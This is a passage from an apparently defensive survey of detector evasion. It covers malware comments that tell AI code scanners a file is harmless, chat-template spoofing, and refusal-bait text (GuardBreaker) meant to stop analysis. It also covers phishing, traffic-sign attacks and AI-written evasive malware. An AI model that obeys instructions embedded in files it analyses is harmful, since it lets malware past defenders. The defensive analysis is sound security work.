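Attackers fool MalConv, a network that reads raw Windows programs, by adding bytes that mean nothing to a person. They need gradients or many test files to find those bytes. An instruction to a language model, if it works, works through its meaning, so it may still succeed after an attacker rewords it completely. It may also succeed against several models with different parameters, because they have all learned the same language.

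The difference isn't absolute, because a language model still calculates its answer from numbers, and attackers can use gradients to choose text that misleads it. The method that Nasr and colleagues adapted for Magika was originally designed to find such text.

A comment also avoids the main difficulty in disguising Android malware, which is keeping the app working. The computer ignores comments, so adding one to a script hardly ever breaks it. But the attacker has to leave the text where the model can read it, whereas packing hides a program's contents from the scanner.

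### One comment, ten scripts

Fetterman calls the technique AI-analysis evasion and traces it through four malware families, with 84 distinct samples collected from January 2025 to July 2026. The earliest family, FRUITSHELL, is a simple script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. Its author put a two-line comment at the top, telling AI systems not to bother analysing the file and falsely describing it as a harmless calculation.

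Over the 15 months after FRUITSHELL first appeared on VirusTotal, Talos found an identical comment in nine other scripts. Fetterman attributes them to at least four actors. None is a version of FRUITSHELL, and some are much more sophisticated. The reuse shows that the technique spreads easily, but not that it works, since an author can paste in two lines without testing them.

*Making sure the checks get printed* (Cadieux, 2026) describes how the technique progressed from simple comments to "template spraying", which targets particular language models. The name probably refers to chat templates, the sets of markers that separate instructions from other text in a model's input. Different models use different markers, so an attacker who imitates several sets is more likely to match the right one. MANTLEMAZE, another of the four families, also exploits vulnerable drivers to disable security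 software from the kernel, the core of the operating system, so it doesn't depend on misleading an AI system.

Check Point's *AI Evasion* describes a different sample as the first documented case. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) analysed that sample in June 2025, five months after the period Talos studied began. Both accounts can be right, because malware may circulate for months before anyone writes about it. The sample looked like an isolated component or an experiment, and the researchers could only speculate about why its author included the text.

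Neither these reports nor broader counts of AI-related malware show how common the technique is. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, gathered 405 samples, but it included malware with any connection to AI, even cryptocurrency miners whose only connection was "ChatGPT" in the filename.

### What a 35% success rate means

Fetterman reports that in Talos's tests, the best versions of the technique steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs. Cadieux, summarising the same research, gives 35% for the techniques in general, but Fetterman's wording is more specific and implies that the average was lower. Check Point's sample seems to have been less effective, since Check Point Research showed that it failed against some language models.

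A rate of 35% is low compared with the 90% or more that many attacks on learned detectors achieve, but those attacks take far more work. A smaller share of malware might get past a complete security product, because other scanners may catch files that the model gets wrong. The rate could also change with a different model or a differently worded question.

Suppose a defender runs the model three times on each file and blocks the file if any run finds it malicious. If the attack has a 35% chance of succeeding in each run, independently of the others, the chance that it succeeds in all three is

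$$0.35^3 \approx 0.043$$

or about 4%. False alarms also increase. If each run wrongly flags 1% of harmless files, three independent runs would flag about 3%. The runs are unlikely to be independent, however, because text that misleads a model once will probably mislead it again. Using three different models should help more, unless the attacker has written text that works on all of them.

Many language models are publicly available, so a malware author can also improve the text by testing different wordings privately and keeping the best. The samples Talos collected may include untested text, so 35% isn't an upper limit on what a careful attacker could achieve.

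### A comment that invites a refusal

An attacker may not need the model to call a file harmless if the system mishandles a missing answer. ESET found an apparent attempt to exploit this in a malicious script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, used early in an attack on a target in Ukraine. The script downloads and installs MATCHBOIL, a program that only this group uses and that brings in further malware.

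The group had added a comment asking for help building a weapon, a request that developers train language models to refuse. ESET named the technique GuardBreaker and thinks the group wanted an AI code scanner to stop before it reached the malicious part of the script. The group is a serious threat to Ukrainian organisations. It typically targets the transport and energy sectors, and researchers have seen it pass targets to Sandworm, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence (Markovic, 2026, *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware to trip AI safety*).

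The idea was not new. In June 2026, Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* included an analysis of similar text at the start of a piece of spyware. The text's position matters because some systems give a model only the beginning of a file. If the model refuses or classifies the file too early, it may never process the malicious code.

ESET also describes related attacks on software packages, which developers download for use in their own programs. In one campaign, attackers put fake system instructions and forbidden requests ahead of the malicious code, and used one of their prompts to tell the model to report the package as clean. In a separate case, the attacker repeated a short phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently to reach the limit on how much text a model can take in at once.

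### Intent and effect

The evidence of UAC-0099's intent is fairly strong. The comment does nothing when the script runs, so it is hard to explain except as a message to whoever or whatever reads the code. In other recent attacks, the group's malware checked whether well-known analysis tools were running, so the group was already trying to avoid analysis.

But this shows only what the attackers hoped would happen. ESET inferred the comment's purpose from its wording and doesn't name any product that the comment fooled. In the earlier case, Check Point says the attempt to evade AI detection failed. The Talos tests are better evidence that such text can work, because they measured its effect on verdicts, but they don't show that it can get malware into a protected network.

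The lack of confirmed victims isn't strong evidence that the technique fails. Researchers can study only the samples that somebody noticed. If a comment in a file had caused a company's only scanner to pass it, the company might never have sent the file to anyone.

### Keeping the file's text as evidence

The defences depend on what the embedded text does to the model's answer.

| Effect on the model | Risk in a careless system | Safer response |
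|---|---|---|
| It calls the file harmless | The file passes | Let other scanners overrule the model |
| It refuses to answer | The system treats "no finding" as "safe" | Send the file for further checks |
| It processes only part of the file | The rest goes unexamined | Mark the analysis as incomplete |

Fetterman recommends building systems that treat text inside a sample as evidence, never as an instruction. This is the right goal, but developers can't guarantee it by telling the model to ignore instructions in the file, because of the missing boundaries that ESET describes. The rest of the system has to limit the damage when the model follows instructions in the file.

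A partial defence for scripts is to remove the comments before asking the model what the code does, then examine them separately. Removing comments doesn't change the program's behaviour, but it leaves any instructions hidden in text that the program uses, such as an error message. Designers can also limit the model to returning a verdict, so that text in a file can't make it close an alert or release a file from quarantine.

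### When the model gives no answer

A refusal doesn't show whether the file is dangerous, so ESET recommends treating missing output as a reason for further checks. If a system does this, the GuardBreaker comment is more likely to draw attention to the script than to protect it.

ESET warns that attackers might deliberately trigger human reviews to cause delays, so sending every refusal to a person could create another weakness. A system can reduce this risk by first running the file in a sandbox or giving it to a different scanner, then asking an analyst only if the result is still unclear.

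Defenders could also use models that refuse less often during security work. Bianco (2026), in *Sorry, I can't help with that*, argues that defenders need to be able to customise a model's safety restrictions, or those restrictions may benefit attackers. Fewer refusals would weaken attacks like GuardBreaker, but wouldn't help against text that persuades a model to call malware harmless.

### Letting other scanners overrule the model

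Other kinds of scanner don't follow instructions in a file. According to the analysis on Schneier on Security, searches for known patterns, measurements of randomness and rules about a program's behaviour all still work, so the technique mainly threatens systems that rely on a language model first. Juraj Janosik, who leads AI work at ESET, told Markovic that some of these other methods may be cheaper and more reliable than a complex AI model. ESET sells products that combine several methods, so it has a commercial interest in this argument, but the technical point is sound.

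Whether an embedded instruction gets malware past the system also depends on how the system combines its detectors' scores. Suppose a conventional scanner gives a malicious script a score of 0.7, the language model gives it 0.1 because of an embedded instruction, and the system blocks anything above 0.5. Averaging the two scores gives 0.4, so the script passes, while using the higher score gives 0.7, so the system blocks it.

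Using the higher score follows the same principle as a monotone malware detector, in which signs of harmlessness can't cancel signs of malice. Text that fools the model then can't hide anything another scanner has found. But the model can no longer clear false alarms from the other scanners, and clearing them may be one reason a team wanted to use it. The rule also doesn't help if the language model is the only component that would have recognised the malware.

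### Text that gives the malware away

Text addressed to AI analysis systems can also help defenders find malware, much as misspellings such as "v1agra" became evidence of spam. *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) describes a Talos toolkit that finds AI-related malware using up to 24 search filters, one of which looks for such text. The toolkit searches information that other systems have already extracted from the files, so analysts don't have to download or run the malware. Scripts that copy the FRUITSHELL comment word for word are especially easy to find.

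The text usually has to be readable, because the model has to understand it. Fetterman argues that it must always be readable and is therefore always detectable, but an attacker can word the same instruction in so many ways that a search for known phrases will miss many of them. Another language model could look for the meaning instead, though it would have to read the same hostile text and might be misled too.

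Harmless files can also contain instructions for AI. Software projects often include notes for AI coding assistants, and security researchers publish examples of prompt injection for others to test. Cadieux recommends treating commands to analysis systems as suspicious when they appear in compiled programs. The developer of an ordinary program has little reason to tell a malware scanner what to conclude, so such a command is stronger evidence of malice in a compiled program than in a folder of source code.

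## How attackers evade detectors in practice

Researchers carried out most of the attacks described so far. Criminals have used some of the simpler ones that don't require gradients, such as hidden text in email and comments addressed to AI analysts. Defenders therefore have to decide how much effort to spend on attacks they have seen only in papers.

### Easier ways to get the same result

Gilmer and colleagues examined the real-world threats that papers on small image changes cited as motivation. They concluded that in most of these cases a sensible attacker would use a different method.

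An attacker can knock over a road sign instead of subtly altering it. A driver who wants to avoid traffic fines could design a licence plate that software misreads, but a person would then check the photograph. A spray that overexposes the plate, or fake mud, would keep that person from reading it too. At a checkpoint with a guard, a good prosthetic disguise is more useful than patterned glasses that fool only the camera.

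Mądry and colleagues had trained an MNIST network to resist small changes. Gilmer and colleagues also attacked this network, without trying to be subtle. They drew a line across each digit at a random angle, which left the digit readable. The network made an error after a median of six tries. A second attack altered only the background pixels and reduced accuracy to zero.

Gilmer and colleagues' argument is about small perturbations, not evasion in general. They treat spam and malware as real contests in which attackers have money at stake, and they think research on spam and malware should start from what those attackers do.

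### One hundred phishing pages

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) tried to find out how attackers evade detectors in practice. They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. The search term "evasion" returned two results, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

They then asked a security company for data from its phishing detector, which uses several image classifiers to compare web pages with those of well-known brands. In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages that imitated or belonged to the 40 most targeted sites. Its results were inconclusive for 9,174 pages, which went to human analysts. Two of the researchers looked through about 4,600 screenshots of these pages, stopping once they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples.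 Most of the others looked unlike anything in the training data, for example because a brand had a new logo.

| Apparent trick | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Overlaid or repeated forms and images | 10 |
| Background pattern | 8 |
| Disguised "log in" text | 6 |
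| Masking | 3 |

Some pages used more than one trick, so the counts add up to more than 100. Phishers have used several of these tricks for decades to stop software from reading text in images. Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that the attackers probably did not compute gradients.

A sample of phishing pages that a commercial detector was uncertain about is good evidence that simple tricks can confuse the detector, but weaker evidence that sophisticated attacks are rare. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar commercial detector, which blocks a page if it is confident that the page is phishing, passes the page if its confidence is low, and sends cases in between to an analyst. An attack that lowers the confidence far enough never reaches the analyst, so a sample of uncertain pages leaves out the most successful evasions.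 The researchers who built the sample also selected pages by eye and could have overlooked changes too small to see.

Some of the tricks may not have been deliberate. A careless phisher could have simply left out the logo, for example. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) used pages from the same set in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*. They point out that only the attacker could confirm the intention, and that nobody without access to the detector can check whether the apparent trick caused its mistake.

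In the slides for their February 2023 talk, Apruzzese and colleagues repeat the question of whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)".

### The victim also has to believe the page

A phishing page that evades the detector still has to persuade someone to type in a password. Tests of the detector alone don't measure this limit on the attacker.

Draganovic and colleagues showed 126 people real phishing pages that had evaded a commercial detector's stricter threshold, without telling them the study was about phishing. Some pages deceived most participants, including IT experts, but most participants easily recognised other pages as fake.

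In a study of 470 people by Yuan and colleagues, participants found real evasive phishing pages easier to recognise than ordinary ones. The comparison is rough, because the ordinary pages came from an older collection and covered more brands. The researchers also made four kinds of evasive page. Three were about as convincing as ordinary phishing, but participants recognised more than 80% of the fourth kind, which had added typing errors. The participants knew they were looking for phishing, so people who aren't expecting it would probably miss more.

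A provider could use such results to decide which of its detector's mistakes to fix first, because a page that gets past the detector does less harm if it fools hardly any people.

### What research papers assume about attackers

Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed all 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning that appeared at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 89% considered only deep neural networks and 63% ran their experiments on images. Only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion, and 20% tested a real system. More than a quarter didn't mention economics, and only three papers gave a cost in money.

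Many papers instead measure the effort an attack takes by the number of queries it makes. A 2021 contest shows how misleading this measure can be. Contestants had to alter ten phishing pages so that they looked the same but evaded seven detectors. Four teams evaded every detector with every page, and the organisers ranked them by how few queries they used.

| Place | Queries | Known effort |
|---|---|---|
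| First | 320 | Two people, finished on day 42 |
| Third | 608 | One person, finished on day 12 |
| Fourth | 9,982 | Mostly automated, probably little human work |

The winning attack used the fewest queries, and the team that finished second used 343. But the winning attack relied on expert knowledge of web pages and may have taken far more work than the automated attack that came fourth. The dates exaggerate the difference somewhat, because the winners waited to see how others did.

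Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, made a similar point in a 2022 discussion that Apruzzese and colleagues quote. He said that the expensive part of an attack was building a tool that could produce many different attacks with no obvious traces in common, rather than computing an adversarial example. He also asked why a company should prioritize adversarial examples when so many attacks of more common kinds already evade detection.

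### Does a lack of evidence mean a lack of attacks?

Some researchers still see gradient attacks as mostly a laboratory problem. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that they are impractical against systems that look for intruders in network traffic, because attackers can't see the model's parameters, outsiders can't easily query it, and its features are so tightly linked that changing one affects others. The paper argues that simple changes made without any knowledge of the model are a likelier threat.

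An organisation that cannot detect attacks on its models will not report any. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, interviewed people at 28 organisations and found that they lacked the tools to detect or respond to such attacks. Even an organisation that finds a disguised file may be unable to tell how the attacker chose the disguise, because the attacker could have arrived at the same bytes by following a gradient, searching at random or making a lucky guess.

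Assumptions about what attackers can't know may also be wrong. Until Google changed the system, Gmail's file-type model had the same parameters as a model that anyone could download. If a criminal had exploited this before researchers did, an outsider might have seen only a PDF that got through.

An attacker also doesn't need gradients to exploit a weakness that gradients reveal. Nasr and colleagues discuss an attacker who makes random changes to a file and keeps the best ones. They assume this attacker would otherwise follow the same strategy as their own attack. The attacker would usually need more trials with random changes, but would be looking for the same errors. Skylight Cyber got malware past Cylance without gradients, by adding text from a game.

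Worst-case tests are therefore useful even if no criminal ever runs one. They can find a weakness before someone finds it by chance, and Google was able to change Gmail's model before the study of it was published. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that researchers should study attackers with perfect knowledge. They object to treating every successful test as an urgent threat, because a company that pays to prevent an unlikely attack has less to spend on common ones.

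### Traffic signs and commercial cars

Attacks on road sign recognition have been tested both in the laboratory and on commercial cars, so the results can be compared directly. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) took published attacks and tested them on four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. Each attack uses printed stickers to stop a car from recognising a sign.

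The researchers rebuilt three attacks and prepared each one against two publicly available substitute models, so these were transfer attacks. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limits, including one car that could do both. These five combinations of car and sign gave 30 tests, and the researchers drove each test three times.

| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Success on commercial cars |
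|---|---|---|
| From 2018 | 18.9% | 10% |
| From 2019 | 46.1% | 10% |
| From 2022 | 89.8% | 0% |
| Average | 51.6% | 6.67% |

The attack failed every time in 28 of the 30 tests and worked every time in the other two, which both targeted the same car's recognition of stop signs. The attack with the best published results never worked, although its designers had reported fooling a commercial car. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) also reports consistent success against a commercial system in real driving. These findings are compatible because an attack can work reliably on one car and fail on most others.

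Part of the difference may come from how cars use the model's output. Three of the four cars remembered a sign until they had passed it. In one test, the researchers showed a sign for one second, hid it for a minute, and then drove past the spot. The cars still responded as if the sign were there.

An attacker who wants to hide a sign from such a car must therefore succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. Suppose the car has ten chances to detect the sign, and the attack independently hides it 90% of the time on each. The chance of hiding it throughout is

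$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

An attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there has to succeed only once. If a fake sign has just a 10% chance of fooling the model at each of ten moments, the chance that it works at least once is

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$$

The usual measure averages success over many video frames, so it would rate the first attack at 90% and the second at 10%. But the second is more likely to work on a car with this kind of memory. When Wang and colleagues accounted for memory, the success rates of some published hiding attacks fell from about 50–90% to at most 6.6%, even when the attacker knew the model's parameters.

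However, memory of signs can't explain all the results on the road. The one car without it resisted every attack, while two attacks fooled a car that had it. Differences between the cars' models and the public substitutes may matter just as much.

The researchers also drove only at 5 mph in bright sunshine, and they had to recreate the attacks because the original code wasn't public. They estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is probably too high, because it counts every car sold by five brands, though they tested only one model from each of four of those brands.

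### The system around the model

An attack's success rate against an isolated model can be higher or lower than its success rate against the complete product. The two attacks that worked on a commercial car did better there than on the academic models in their original papers. More often, the rest of the system makes the attack harder.

Apruzzese and colleagues describe four layers in Facebook's defences against spam. The first looks for automated behaviour, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for unusual patterns of activity. Only the fourth examines the content itself, using the kind of neural network that researchers usually attack. A spammer who sends thousands of test posts may never reach that network. Blocked spammers usually can't tell which layer stopped them, and the same post can get different responses at different times.

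In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers judge attacks too leniently. Their main example is a published attack on software that flags suspicious access to hospital records. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who knows the detector's parameters and some of the hospital's access log. In the weaker version, the attacker knows 30% of the log, or about 24,700 entries a week. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day would know about 140 entries a week from their own work. To get the rest and the detector's parameters, the attacker would probably need help from the IT staff, who might be able to bypass the detector altogether.

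Eykholt and colleagues suggest that defenders look for the preparation an attack requires. Programs that search for a way past a model send it large numbers of unusual, closely related inputs, which makes them easy to distinguish from ordinary users. In their tests, simple checks for such inputs stopped existing query attacks. But these checks can't detect testing on the attacker's own computer, which is possible with the public version of Gmail's model or an offline copy of an antivirus product.

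Extra layers don't guarantee safety either. The phishing detector that struggled with blurred logos combined several models, and Nasr and colleagues got their PDF through Gmail's complete system. The only way to find out how much the other layers help is to test the whole product.

### What organisations report

Surveys suggest that few organisations prioritise attacks on their models. Apruzzese and colleagues report that most participants in the interviews by Kumar and colleagues didn't know how to respond to questions about such attacks, and worried most about poisoning. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey of people who work with machine learning, concludes that security incidents involving models are less common than other security incidents. It cites an earlier study of 15 interviews that found evidence of real attacks, but only rudimentary ones.

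The low priority could reflect experience, ignorance or both. People who have never looked for attacks on their models can't say how often they happen. Companies may also prefer not to discuss successful attacks, and those that agree to be interviewed may be more interested in security than most. The surveys are therefore better evidence of what organisations prepare for than of what attackers do.

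Public collections of incidents have their own biases. The AI Incident Database contains only what somebody noticed and reported, and a keyword search misses reports that use other terms. Spam is too ordinary to report, whether or not a filter blocks it, so the most common form of evasion hardly appears in the database.

Collections of attack cases can also make attacks by researchers look like crimes. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real cases, most of them from ATLAS, a public knowledge base run by the research organisation MITRE. In some, academics attacked production systems without malice. In others, measures unrelated to machine learning could have largely prevented the attack.

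*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) found that unsophisticated attacks were more likely than adversarial examples and "just as hard to defend against".

### Are AI tools making evasion cheaper?

Berlin's remark suggests that AI could help attackers most by producing many different attacks that share no traces. If that part takes the most effort, a model that can rewrite text or code on demand could do much of it. The evidence so far includes real attacks, malware still in development and demonstrations by researchers.

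Real attacks mostly involve text, such as the varied filler that Barracuda found hidden in phishing emails. Spammers were already adding innocent words to their messages twenty years ago, and AI has made this method easier to vary.

Malware that rewrites itself is also an old idea. Gilmer and colleagues noted in 2018 that skilled malware authors already encrypted their code and varied the routine that decrypted it. In November 2025 Google's threat intelligence group described PROMPTFLUX, a malicious script designed to use Google's Gemini model to rewrite its own code so that antivirus software would miss it. The script was still in development, and its author had disabled the rewriting function in the sample that Google examined. Google also saw no sign that the script could compromise a victim's computer. PROMPTFLUX is therefore evidence only that malware authors are trying to use language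 models this way.

The same year, Kyle Avery, a researcher at the security company Outflank, trained a fairly small, publicly available language model to write malware that could evade Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, a widely used commercial product. About 8% of the model's attempts succeeded. Avery reported spending about three months on the project and roughly $1,500 on training.

If attempts succeed independently, a rate of 8% means one success in every 12 or 13 tries on average. An attacker can easily make that many tries privately on a copy of the product, but trying is much riskier if failures alert the defender. The training bill also leaves out three months of an expert's time. But once the model exists, its owner can reuse it or share it with people who lack that expertise, and each further attempt costs very little.
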